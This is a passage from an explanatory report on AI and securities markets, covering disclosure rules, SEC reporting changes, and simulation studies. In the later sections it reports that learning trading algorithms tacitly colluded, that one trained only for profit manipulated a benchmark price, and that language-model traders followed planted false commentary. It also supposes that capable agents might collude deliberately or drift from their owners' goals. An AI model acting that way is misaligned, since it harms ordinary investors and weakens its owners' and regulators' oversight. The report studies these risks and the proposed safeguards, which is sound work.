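Publication removes an information advantage more completely than any trading rule, because nobody can profit from a figure that the retailer has already announced. European companies must already publish inside information as soon as possible, with some exceptions. Poelzig and Dittrich think AI could help companies notice what they need to disclose, but want people to decide whether to delay disclosure and how to respond to false reports.

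Faster disclosure has drawbacks, though. A sales figure that a company publishes within days may need correction, and rivals can read it. Investors with the fastest systems also benefit first from each new document.

The United States is considering the opposite course. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting listed companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, which has been the rule since 1970. According to *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), a company could file one new half-yearly form in place of three quarterly ones, but quarterly reporting would remain the default. The SEC's chair, Atkins (2026), noted that the proposal would not affect earnings calls and releases, whose timing companies decide for themselves.

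By August 8, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the SEC's plan to cut company filings, according to a tracker run by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, and cited in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. In October, Zach (2026) wrote in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* that no federal rule proposal had ever met so much opposition. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the CFA Institute and two other professional bodies warned that half-yearly filings would widen information gaps and raise costs.

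The plan was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that four accounting professors, including Zhu, thought the SEC had overstated the plan's benefits and understated its harms.

Less frequent reporting would make inference more valuable. Suppose the retailer's first-quarter sales now stay private for three weeks, and would stay private for 16 weeks if the company published only half-yearly results. Noise traders would keep trading throughout. If their orders are unrelated from week to week, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of time, so it would be 2.3 times as large:

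$$\sqrt{16/3} \approx 2.3$$

In the earlier model, informed traders' profit is proportional to that figure. A single outsider with a 90% reliable estimate of first-quarter sales would earn about $109,500 instead of $47,400, and noise traders would lose the same amount. The gain would be smaller if a rival's results revealed those sales in the meantime, and there would be none if the retailer still issued a quarterly earnings release.

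Fewer reports would also leave AI systems less to read. In Al Ameen's terms, investors could settle fewer questions from the public record, however good their AI systems were. An individual with a chatbot would lose more than a fund with card records, because the fund would still receive new data every day. Half-yearly reporting would thus favour investors who buy data over those who only interpret public documents.

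The SEC also wants shorter reports. In January 2026 Atkins issued a statement on reforming Regulation S-K, which contains most disclosure requirements outside the financial statements. CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* reports that observers expected a proposal in the autumn to streamline disclosure by the largest companies. Thomson Reuters' *SEC’s Atkins says no-action policy shift yields few proxy season disruptions* reports that Atkins backs a "materiality overlay", apparently a general test that would let companies omit details investors do not need.

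Language models have weakened the case for shorter company reports, though long reports still burden human readers and repetitive text could be cut without harming anyone. The Buffalo researchers found lower trading costs after ChatGPT's release at companies whose complicated filings AI could explain well. Cutting substantive detail from those filings would remove information that ordinary investors have only recently become able to use.

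### Publishing informed traders' positions sooner

Regulators can also reduce information rents by making informed traders disclose their positions. Large US investment managers have up to 45 days after each quarter ends to report their shareholdings, and those reports omit short positions. In the European Union, an investor whose short position reaches 0.5% of a company's share capital must publish it by the next trading day. Faster reports of short positions would have helped the individuals who bought shares in retailers that short sellers with satellite data were betting against.

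In theory, the effect could be large. In 2001, Steven Huddart, John Hughes and Carolyn Levine worked out what happens in Kyle's model if an insider must publish each trade immediately after making it. The insider responds by adding random purchases and sales, so that no single trade reveals the inside information. With the retailer's figures and a fixed total amount of noise trading, the insider makes $50,000 under their equations, however many rounds of trading there are. An insider who can trade continuously without publishing makes $100,000. Publication also halves noise traders' losses and makes the price accurate sooner.

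The same rule would take half the reward from an honest researcher. A fund that spends $60,000 to learn something worth $100,000 would make $40,000 without publication but lose $10,000 with it, so it would stop the research. This is acceptable if the research only reveals next month's sales early, but it does serious harm if the fund would have uncovered an accounting fraud. A regulator could reduce the harm by delaying publication long enough for a fund to recover its costs, but the right delay would vary with the kind of research.

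### Rules for whole systems

Case-by-case enforcement may not keep up with trading by large numbers of AI systems. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, predicts that regulators will move towards rules that apply in advance to the whole market, with lighter penalties and less attention to each trader's intentions. The argument rests mainly on market manipulation, which the law currently defines by intent. In simulations by Rauterberg and colleagues, algorithms told only to maximise profit learned to trade at a loss to shift a benchmark price, because they held a larger contract tied to that price. Nobody had intended the manipulation, so it would be hard to punish under existing law.

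Trading is a promising place for such rules because orders already pass through brokers and exchanges, which can check them. One possible model is the FAIRR Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would have made people who deploy AI liable for its violations of securities law without proof of intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended in January 2025. Rauterberg notes that the exception for reasonable steps would in practice create a negligence standard. That is close to compliance by design, although Poelzig and Dittrich start from a presumption against the trader, while the bill would have removed the government's need to prove intent.

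Both proposals would make a chatbot's report less useful as a defence and give the bank in the takeover example a strong reason to keep deal files out of its traders' system. Neither would affect a fund that infers the retailer's sales from public documents, because that fund has broken no rules. The proposals might even strengthen its position, since large firms can more easily afford to document their precautions than small ones.

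Rauterberg also suggests that regulators could try to improve market quality directly, regardless of traders' intent. This approach could cover trading on lawful inferences, for example by limiting how fast or how heavily the best-informed funds trade. But market quality includes both accurate prices and liquidity, which can conflict, so a regulator would have to decide how much ordinary investors should pay for more accurate prices.

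## 2021 to 2026: Trading algorithms, collusion and market stability

A market can go wrong even if every trader obeys the law. Rauterberg's simulated algorithms manipulated a benchmark price although nobody had told them to. Similar behavior could undermine the more reassuring results about AI inference, which depend on competition. In Kyle's model with many informed traders, noise traders lose less as more people trade on the same information, because rivals undercut one another. But algorithms that learn from experience may learn not to compete. Many traders relying on similar AI systems may also make the same mistake at the same time.

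### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward for each, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Q-learning, which dates from 1989, is one of the simplest versions. The program keeps a table in which each row is a situation, such as "the share is worth $110 and last traded at $105", and each column is an action, such as "buy 5,000 shares". The number in each cell, called Q, is the program's current estimate of what it will earn from now on if it takes that action in that situation.

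Every round of trading has the same four steps:

1. The program finds the row for the current situation.
2. It usually takes the action with the highest Q, but now and then picks one at random to find out what happens.
3. It sees its profit and the new situation.
4. It adjusts the Q of the action it took.

The adjustment follows a formula:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\text{profit} + \delta \times \text{best } Q \text{ in the new situation})$$

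$\alpha$ is the forgetting rate, the fraction of the old estimate that the program discards at each update, and $\delta$ is how much a dollar earned next round is worth now. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.95, and the program's estimate for buying 5,000 shares is $400,000. It buys them, makes $30,000 this round, and reaches a situation whose highest Q is also $400,000. The new estimate is 0.9 × $400,000 + 0.1 × ($30,000 + $380,000), or $401,000.

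The program contains no theory of how markets work and can run without information that it has rivals. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put several such programs in the place of the informed traders in an extended version of Kyle's model. Each round, the programs receive the share's current value and the previous round's price and value, but not the noise traders' orders. The extended model also includes investors who buy more when the price falls and less when it rises, without considering what the price implies about value.

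Dou and colleagues found that trading algorithms learned to trade less aggressively on their information and earned more than they would have by competing, although they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. The algorithms reached this result in two ways, depending on the market.

### Collusion that a threat holds together

Suppose two algorithms, A and B, both know that the retailer's share is worth $110. It trades at $100, and each share ordered raises the price by $0.0005, an amount that stays fixed for now. The table shows what they earn in one round from different orders.

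| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | $105.00 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 7,500 | 5,000 | $106.25 | $28,125 | $18,750 |
| 6,667 | 6,667 | $106.67 | $22,222 | $22,222 |

Together they do best by buying 5,000 shares each. But if B buys 5,000, A does better by buying 7,500, and the same is true for B if A buys 5,000. If they meet only once, they end up in the bottom row.

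If the two traders meet every round, each can punish the other for cheating. Both buy 5,000 shares as long as the last price was near $105. If it was much higher, both switch to 6,667 shares for a few rounds. A trader who cheats gains $3,125 once and loses about $2,800 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to deter a trader who values future profits almost as much as present ones. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Edward Green and Robert Porter described it in 1984 as a way for a cartel to survive when its members cannot see each other's sales.

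When there was little noise trading and price-sensitive investors strongly influenced prices, Dou and colleagues' algorithms learned to hold back most of the time. After a large deviation in the price, they traded as aggressively as they would if they were competing, which cut everyone's profits.

The strategy depends on each trader noticing when the other cheats. In the example, A's extra 2,500 shares raise the price by $1.25. If noise orders have a standard deviation of 10,000 shares, as in the earlier examples, they typically move the price by $5, so B cannot tell cheating from noise.

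In Kyle's original model, less noise would not make the cheat easier to detect. If the standard deviation of noise orders fell to 1,000 shares, the dealer would make the price ten times as sensitive to orders, and the informed traders would cut their orders to a tenth. A's extra 250 shares would still move the price by $1.25, and the noise by $5. With price-sensitive investors, price impact need not rise as noise falls, because these investors absorb orders without treating them as news. If price impact stays at $0.0005 while noise falls to 1,000 shares, noise moves the price by only 50 cents and the cheat is easier to detect.

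Dou and colleagues proved more generally that fully rational traders cannot sustain collusion with price triggers when noise trading is heavy or prices are efficient. Colluding traders need a price that reveals cheating, but they also need their own orders to move the price only slightly, because otherwise collusion would earn little. They cannot meet both requirements in these markets.

### Collusion by mistake

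The algorithms colluded in those markets anyway, because of a flaw in how they learn. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

Suppose that a cautious order always earns $20,000, while an aggressive one earns $65,000 when noise traders push the price the right way and loses $15,000 when they push it the wrong way. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the aggressive order is better, earning $25,000 on average. Suppose also that future rounds don't matter, the forgetting rate is 0.5, and the program starts with the correct estimates.

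If the aggressive order loses money in the first round, its estimate falls to 0.5 × $25,000 − 0.5 × $15,000, or $5,000. That is below $20,000, so the program switches to the cautious order. It then stops learning about the aggressive order, whose estimate stays at $5,000 unless a random experiment corrects it. If the aggressive order makes money instead, its estimate rises to $45,000 and the program keeps using it. A loss in the next round would then lower the estimate to $15,000, and the program would switch. Acting on an estimate that is too high corrects it, but only a random experiment can correct one that is too low.

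Large orders have the most variable profits, so the algorithms are most likely to stop placing them. Every algorithm ends up trading too little on its information. Each would gain by trading more, but none learns this. All of them earn more than they would if they competed, so their results give no sign of a mistake.

A higher forgetting rate makes the bias worse. At a rate of 0.5, one loss is enough to make the program avoid the aggressive order, compared with 14 losses in a row at a rate of 0.01. Consistent with this, Dou and colleagues found that profits from this kind of collusion rose with the forgetting rate and depended little on the amount of random experimentation.

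Less noise trading makes price-trigger collusion more profitable but weakens the learning bias, the other route to collusion, so no level of noise trading rules out collusion. The algorithms' extra profit comes mainly from price-sensitive investors when they collude through price triggers, and mainly from noise traders when they collude through the learning bias.

### What collusion costs everyone else

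Kyle's equations give the size of the effect in the extreme case where informed traders collude perfectly and so trade like a single insider. In the earlier example with no insider, ten outsiders have the same 90% reliable estimate of the retailer's value. If they collude instead of competing, noise traders' losses rise by about 74%, from $27,300 to $47,400, and price impact rises by the same proportion. The price removes 45% of the uncertainty about value instead of 82%.

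These are the same results as when only one fund has the estimate. Giving ten or a hundred firms access to an AI system protects ordinary investors only if the firms compete. The algorithms in the simulations colluded less completely than this, but their collusion also made markets less liquid, prices less informative and mispricing greater.

The earlier result that more informed traders compete their rents away may therefore not hold when the traders are learning algorithms. The number of traders still matters, because in Dou and colleagues' theory, collusion through price triggers weakens as the number of informed traders grows. Counting the funds with access to an estimate is useful to a regulator, but the count alone is not enough to tell whether they are competing.

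Enforcement would be difficult because competition law depends on finding an agreement or communication between rivals, and the algorithms had neither. High profits would not prove collusion either, as Banerjee and colleagues' model showed. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, had already noted that machines in high-frequency trading were cooperating without human input.

### Would real trading systems collude?

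Dou and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept. Real markets do use reinforcement learning, including in a Nasdaq order type that the SEC has approved, but there are several reasons to doubt that the result applies fully to those markets.

Q-learning needs a very large number of rounds. If an algorithm needed 100,000 rounds to learn to collude, it would take 25,000 years at one round per quarterly earnings season, but about a year of US trading days at one round a minute. So collusion by trial and error is more plausible in fast trading, where each round lasts a minute or less, than among funds that estimate the retailer's quarterly sales. Firms can speed up learning by training on recorded prices, but these don't respond to the algorithm's trades, so it could not learn from them how live rivals would react, including by punishing it. It could still pick up the learning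 bias, which requires only noise.

The simulated algorithms also all had identical settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but is not necessary for it. They argue that real systems may become just as similar because their owners build on the same AI models. A shared supplier would then act like the hub of a cartel, even if the firms using it never met. This has happened in online retail, where many shops use the same provider's pricing software.

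They also argue that no trader would want to upgrade, since a better algorithm would make rivals upgrade too until nobody earned much. This is less convincing, because a firm that upgrades first keeps the gain until the others catch up, and hedge funds already compete to hire engineers for this purpose. A has the same incentive to buy a better algorithm as to buy 7,500 shares, and an upgrade is harder for rivals to notice than a large order.

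### Algorithms that plan ahead

A basic Q-learning program reacts to situations it has met before, whereas a planning algorithm uses a model of the market to work out what is likely to happen several rounds ahead before it acts. It could make money without knowing anything about a share's value if it could predict how other people will react to price changes.

Suppose the retailer's share is worth $100 and trades at $100. Trend followers will buy 15,000 shares if the price rises to $105, and sell them all once it starts to fall. Two planning algorithms each buy 5,000 shares, which raises the price to $105. The trend followers' purchases then raise it to $112.50. Both algorithms sell, the price falls to $107.50, and each makes $12,500. The trend followers sell last, at $100, and lose $187,500. Most of that goes to the dealer, who sold them the shares at $112.50.

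If algorithm B sells one round before algorithm A, B gets $110 a share and makes $25,000. B's sale starts the price falling, the trend followers sell, and A gets only $100 a share and loses $25,000. Because selling second loses money, the two algorithms push the price up together and unwind their positions together without any agreement. The same risk limits how long the bubble can last, because selling too early is better for each algorithm than selling too late.

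The scheme works only if there are trend followers and other informed traders stay out. An investor who knows the share is worth $100 would sell at $105 and stop the rise. Accurate inference by outsiders is therefore a defence against this kind of bubble, provided they trade against it rather than join in.

### Ten estimates and ten copies

Algorithms can also trade in the same direction without colluding because they share a mistake, as the ten outsiders with one AI system did in the earlier model. If ten funds' estimates of the retailer's share value are each typically off by $10 and the errors are unrelated, the average of the estimates will typically be off by about $3.16. If the ten estimates are copies of one, averaging removes none of the error.

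Most real cases lie between the two. Let $\sigma$ be the typical error, $N$ the number of estimates, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two errors. The variance of the average error is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as more estimates come in, but the second does not depend on $N$. The table gives the typical error of the average when $\sigma$ is $10.

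| Correlation between errors | 1 estimate | 10 estimates | 1,000 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $3.16 | $0.32 |
| 0.5 | $10.00 | $7.42 | $7.07 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

If the errors in a set of estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates removes about a quarter of the error, and adding 990 more removes almost nothing. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a related result, that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is better than what each person used before.

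Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly language models trade. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied in the gap between a share's price and its value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they separated the trading that responded to the gap from the remainder, then compared the remainders across models. These were correlated strongly enough that averaging any number of models would cut their variance by only about half, from 0.021 to 0.010, and their standard deviation by about 31%.

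The correlation was higher between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference, so a fund that buys models from three suppliers may get less diversity than it expects. The evidence is fairly thin, because seven models make only 21 pairs, and the pairs are not independent, since each model appears in six of them. The remaining correlation is also not all due to mistakes, since two good analysts who rightly take account of the same downgrade will trade alike.

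### Language-model agents in a simulated market

Ross and colleagues then had language models trade a simulated stock whose value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to $90 after another third. In each market, one language model ran all the AI traders, and the rest were noise traders. As AI traders made up more of the market, the price followed the stock's value more closely, whichever model ran them.

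The price was most accurate when Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ran every trader, with an average error of about $1.33. That model traded most aggressively on gaps between price and value. The average error was about $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable but more cautious model. Under-reaction to information thus made prices less accurate here, as it did among the Q-learning algorithms.

The task was easy in one respect, because every AI trader received a noisy estimate of the share's value each round. The experiment therefore tested whether models act sensibly on a good estimate, not whether they can produce one.

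In another experiment, each trader also received eight pieces of market commentary in every round. When the commentary was the usual mixture of good and bad news, the models still improved on the noise traders. When all eight pieces claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high, the models did worse than the noise traders. After the value rose to $120, a model that believed the commentary would value the share at about $92 to $96 and sell at $100 when it should have been buying. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

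Sharing a model therefore helps a market when the shared information is right and harms it when the information is wrong, and more users make both effects larger. The commentary was an unusually severe test because it told the models to trade on the lower figure and never stopped, and nobody in the market had any reason to doubt it. People given the same instructions might have done no better, but Ross and colleagues did not test this. The experiment shows what could happen if nobody checks a false story. In 2013, a false report of explosions at the White House did no lasting damage to prices because other traders could check it.

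### Withdrawals from a fund

Herding can be rational as well as mistaken, particularly when investors withdraw money from a fund. Suppose 100 investors each have $100 in a fund that holds $10,000 of bonds. The fund pays $100 to each investor who leaves, but it has to raise the money by selling bonds quickly at 80 cents on the dollar. If ten investors leave, the fund sells $1,250 of bonds to raise $1,000, and the other 90 are left with about $97 each. If 50 leave, the rest have $75 each.

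If the bonds are sound and will soon gain 10%, everyone does best if everyone stays. But staying beats taking $100 now only if no more than 26 others leave, so an investor who expects 30 to leave should leave too. Because each investor's best choice depends on what they think the others will do, a warning that everybody reads can empty the fund even if it is false.

In simulations of this game, Q-learning investors generally coordinated well, but when the fund's assets might default they withdrew more than they should have, which made the fund more fragile. The bias described earlier is a plausible reason, since an algorithm that loses money once by staying may not try staying again. Language-model investors understood the structure of the game but held different beliefs about what the others would do, which made their withdrawals harder to predict.

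That disagreement is in tension with Ross and colleagues' finding that capable models behave alike, though the tasks differ. Models can't look up what others will do in the documents, so models that agree about a company's value may still disagree about a run on a fund. Such disagreement would make a sudden mass withdrawal less likely, but it would also make any particular withdrawal harder to predict.

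### The case that AI steadies markets

Human traders are not a stable benchmark for trading algorithms. In a classic laboratory experiment, participants can work out an asset's exact value, yet they regularly bid the price far above it before the price crashes. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues ran this experiment with language models instead of people, sometimes using one model for every trader and sometimes several models in the same market. The models mostly kept the price near the asset's value, and bubbles were small.

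Real markets offer some support. Sheng and colleagues found wider spreads when few hedge funds used AI, but these disappeared as its use became more common. Traders who read news correctly also limit how far a rumour can push a price. An AI agent that follows its instructions will not sell out of fear. If it can check a story against several sources within seconds, it may stop a panic that slower readers would have joined.

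The strength of this argument depends as much on variety among the agents' owners as on variety among the models. A pension fund that invests for 30 years and a hedge fund that must repay its lenders tomorrow can use the same AI estimate and still trade in opposite directions, so one can buy when the other sells into a falling price. If agents with the same estimate also have the same deadlines and the same limits on losses, nobody is left to take the other side of their trades.

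### What the simulations leave out

The simulated markets lack several things that would soften a shock. Ross and colleagues' dealer always charges a spread of 0.5%, whereas a real dealer who suspects that customers know more would widen it, which would slow trading. The simulations also have no funds looking for mispriced shares, although in a real market a share worth $120 that trades at $95 would attract them. Real companies can also deny a false story.

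Ross and colleagues' simulation also left out features that would make a shock worse. It had only one share and its traders could not borrow, so no fund had to sell other companies' shares to repay a lender, which is one way losses spread. It also could not include a mistake shared across hundreds of companies, which would not average out in a diversified portfolio.

The systems in the experiments are also a poor match for current ones. A Q-learning program with a small table has little in common with a language-model agent that can reason about its rivals, and the models that Ross and colleagues tested were already weaker than the best available when their paper appeared in September 2026. More capable models might recognize planted commentary. They might also collude deliberately, without the thousands of rounds that Q-learning needs.

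The professional traders in St. Clair's report were reluctant to hand over control, so there is little real behaviour to compare the simulations with. The simulations are therefore good evidence that these failures are possible and that some conditions make them more likely, but not of how frequent or large the failures will be.

### What central banks propose

The Bank of England has been among the most active authorities on this subject, and its concern has grown. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, described two ways in which firms' use of AI models might endanger financial stability. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in markets, but that herding was a possible one, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He gave a stronger warning in November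 2026 in *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England), a speech to quantitative-finance researchers. He said autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running scenarios and simulations focused on herding. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank said risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly". By October it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial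 Sector* (2026).

Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, gave the fullest account of possible remedies in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond alike to the same triggers, they could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives have drifted from what their owners intended. She doubted that a human could realistically approve everything an agent does.

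Breeden raised three possible safeguards: markets resilient enough to withstand the agents' behaviour, agents whose objectives include public policy goals, and guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far. US exchanges, for example, normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. A kill switch would shut down faulty systems.

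A trading pause suits a sudden crash that starts with a shared mistake, because it gives people time to check the facts. It would help less with the other problems in this section. Collusion makes prices move less than they should, so it would never trigger a price limit. In Ross and colleagues' experiment with false commentary, a share whose value had jumped to $120 could stay near $100, which would not trigger a rule based on sharp falls. Pauses can also cause selling if traders rush to get out before the limit is reached. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, two of which it had cut short.

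Kill switches have a different drawback. If the agents supply much of the market's liquidity, turning them all off in a crisis removes that liquidity when sellers need it most. The ChatGPT outages of 2023 are a poor guide to this risk, because few people depended on the technology then and no agents were making markets. The European Central Bank notes in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that heavy reliance on a few outside suppliers adds to operational risk. A failure at one of them could have the same effect as a kill switch.

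Adding public goals to an agent's objectives would address collusion and herding more directly, but a firm whose agent holds back from selling in a crisis bears the loss while everyone else benefits. Firms would have little reason to do it voluntarily, so a regulator would have to check what the objectives do in practice. One way to check is to test agents together before a crisis. In June 2026 the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos*, a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. Its stated aims include comparing the agents with simpler rule-based traders, finding out what makes the agents' behaviour correlated, and testing ways to change it.

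The Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee considered the use of AI agents in the most important parts of the financial system still limited, and wanted safeguards to increase as agents gained authority. It warned that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent worked as intended. In a survey that the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support human-controlled decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

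Brunnermeier proposes a more drastic precaution for a future in which people can no longer interpret what AI agents do. He would divide markets into segments and preserve one as a human fallback. He would also have central banks follow simpler rules and be clearer about their intentions, since agents may exploit ambiguity better than people can. Splitting a market would leave fewer buyers and sellers in each part, even in ordinary times, and the fallback would work only if enough people kept trading there while the faster market was functioning well.
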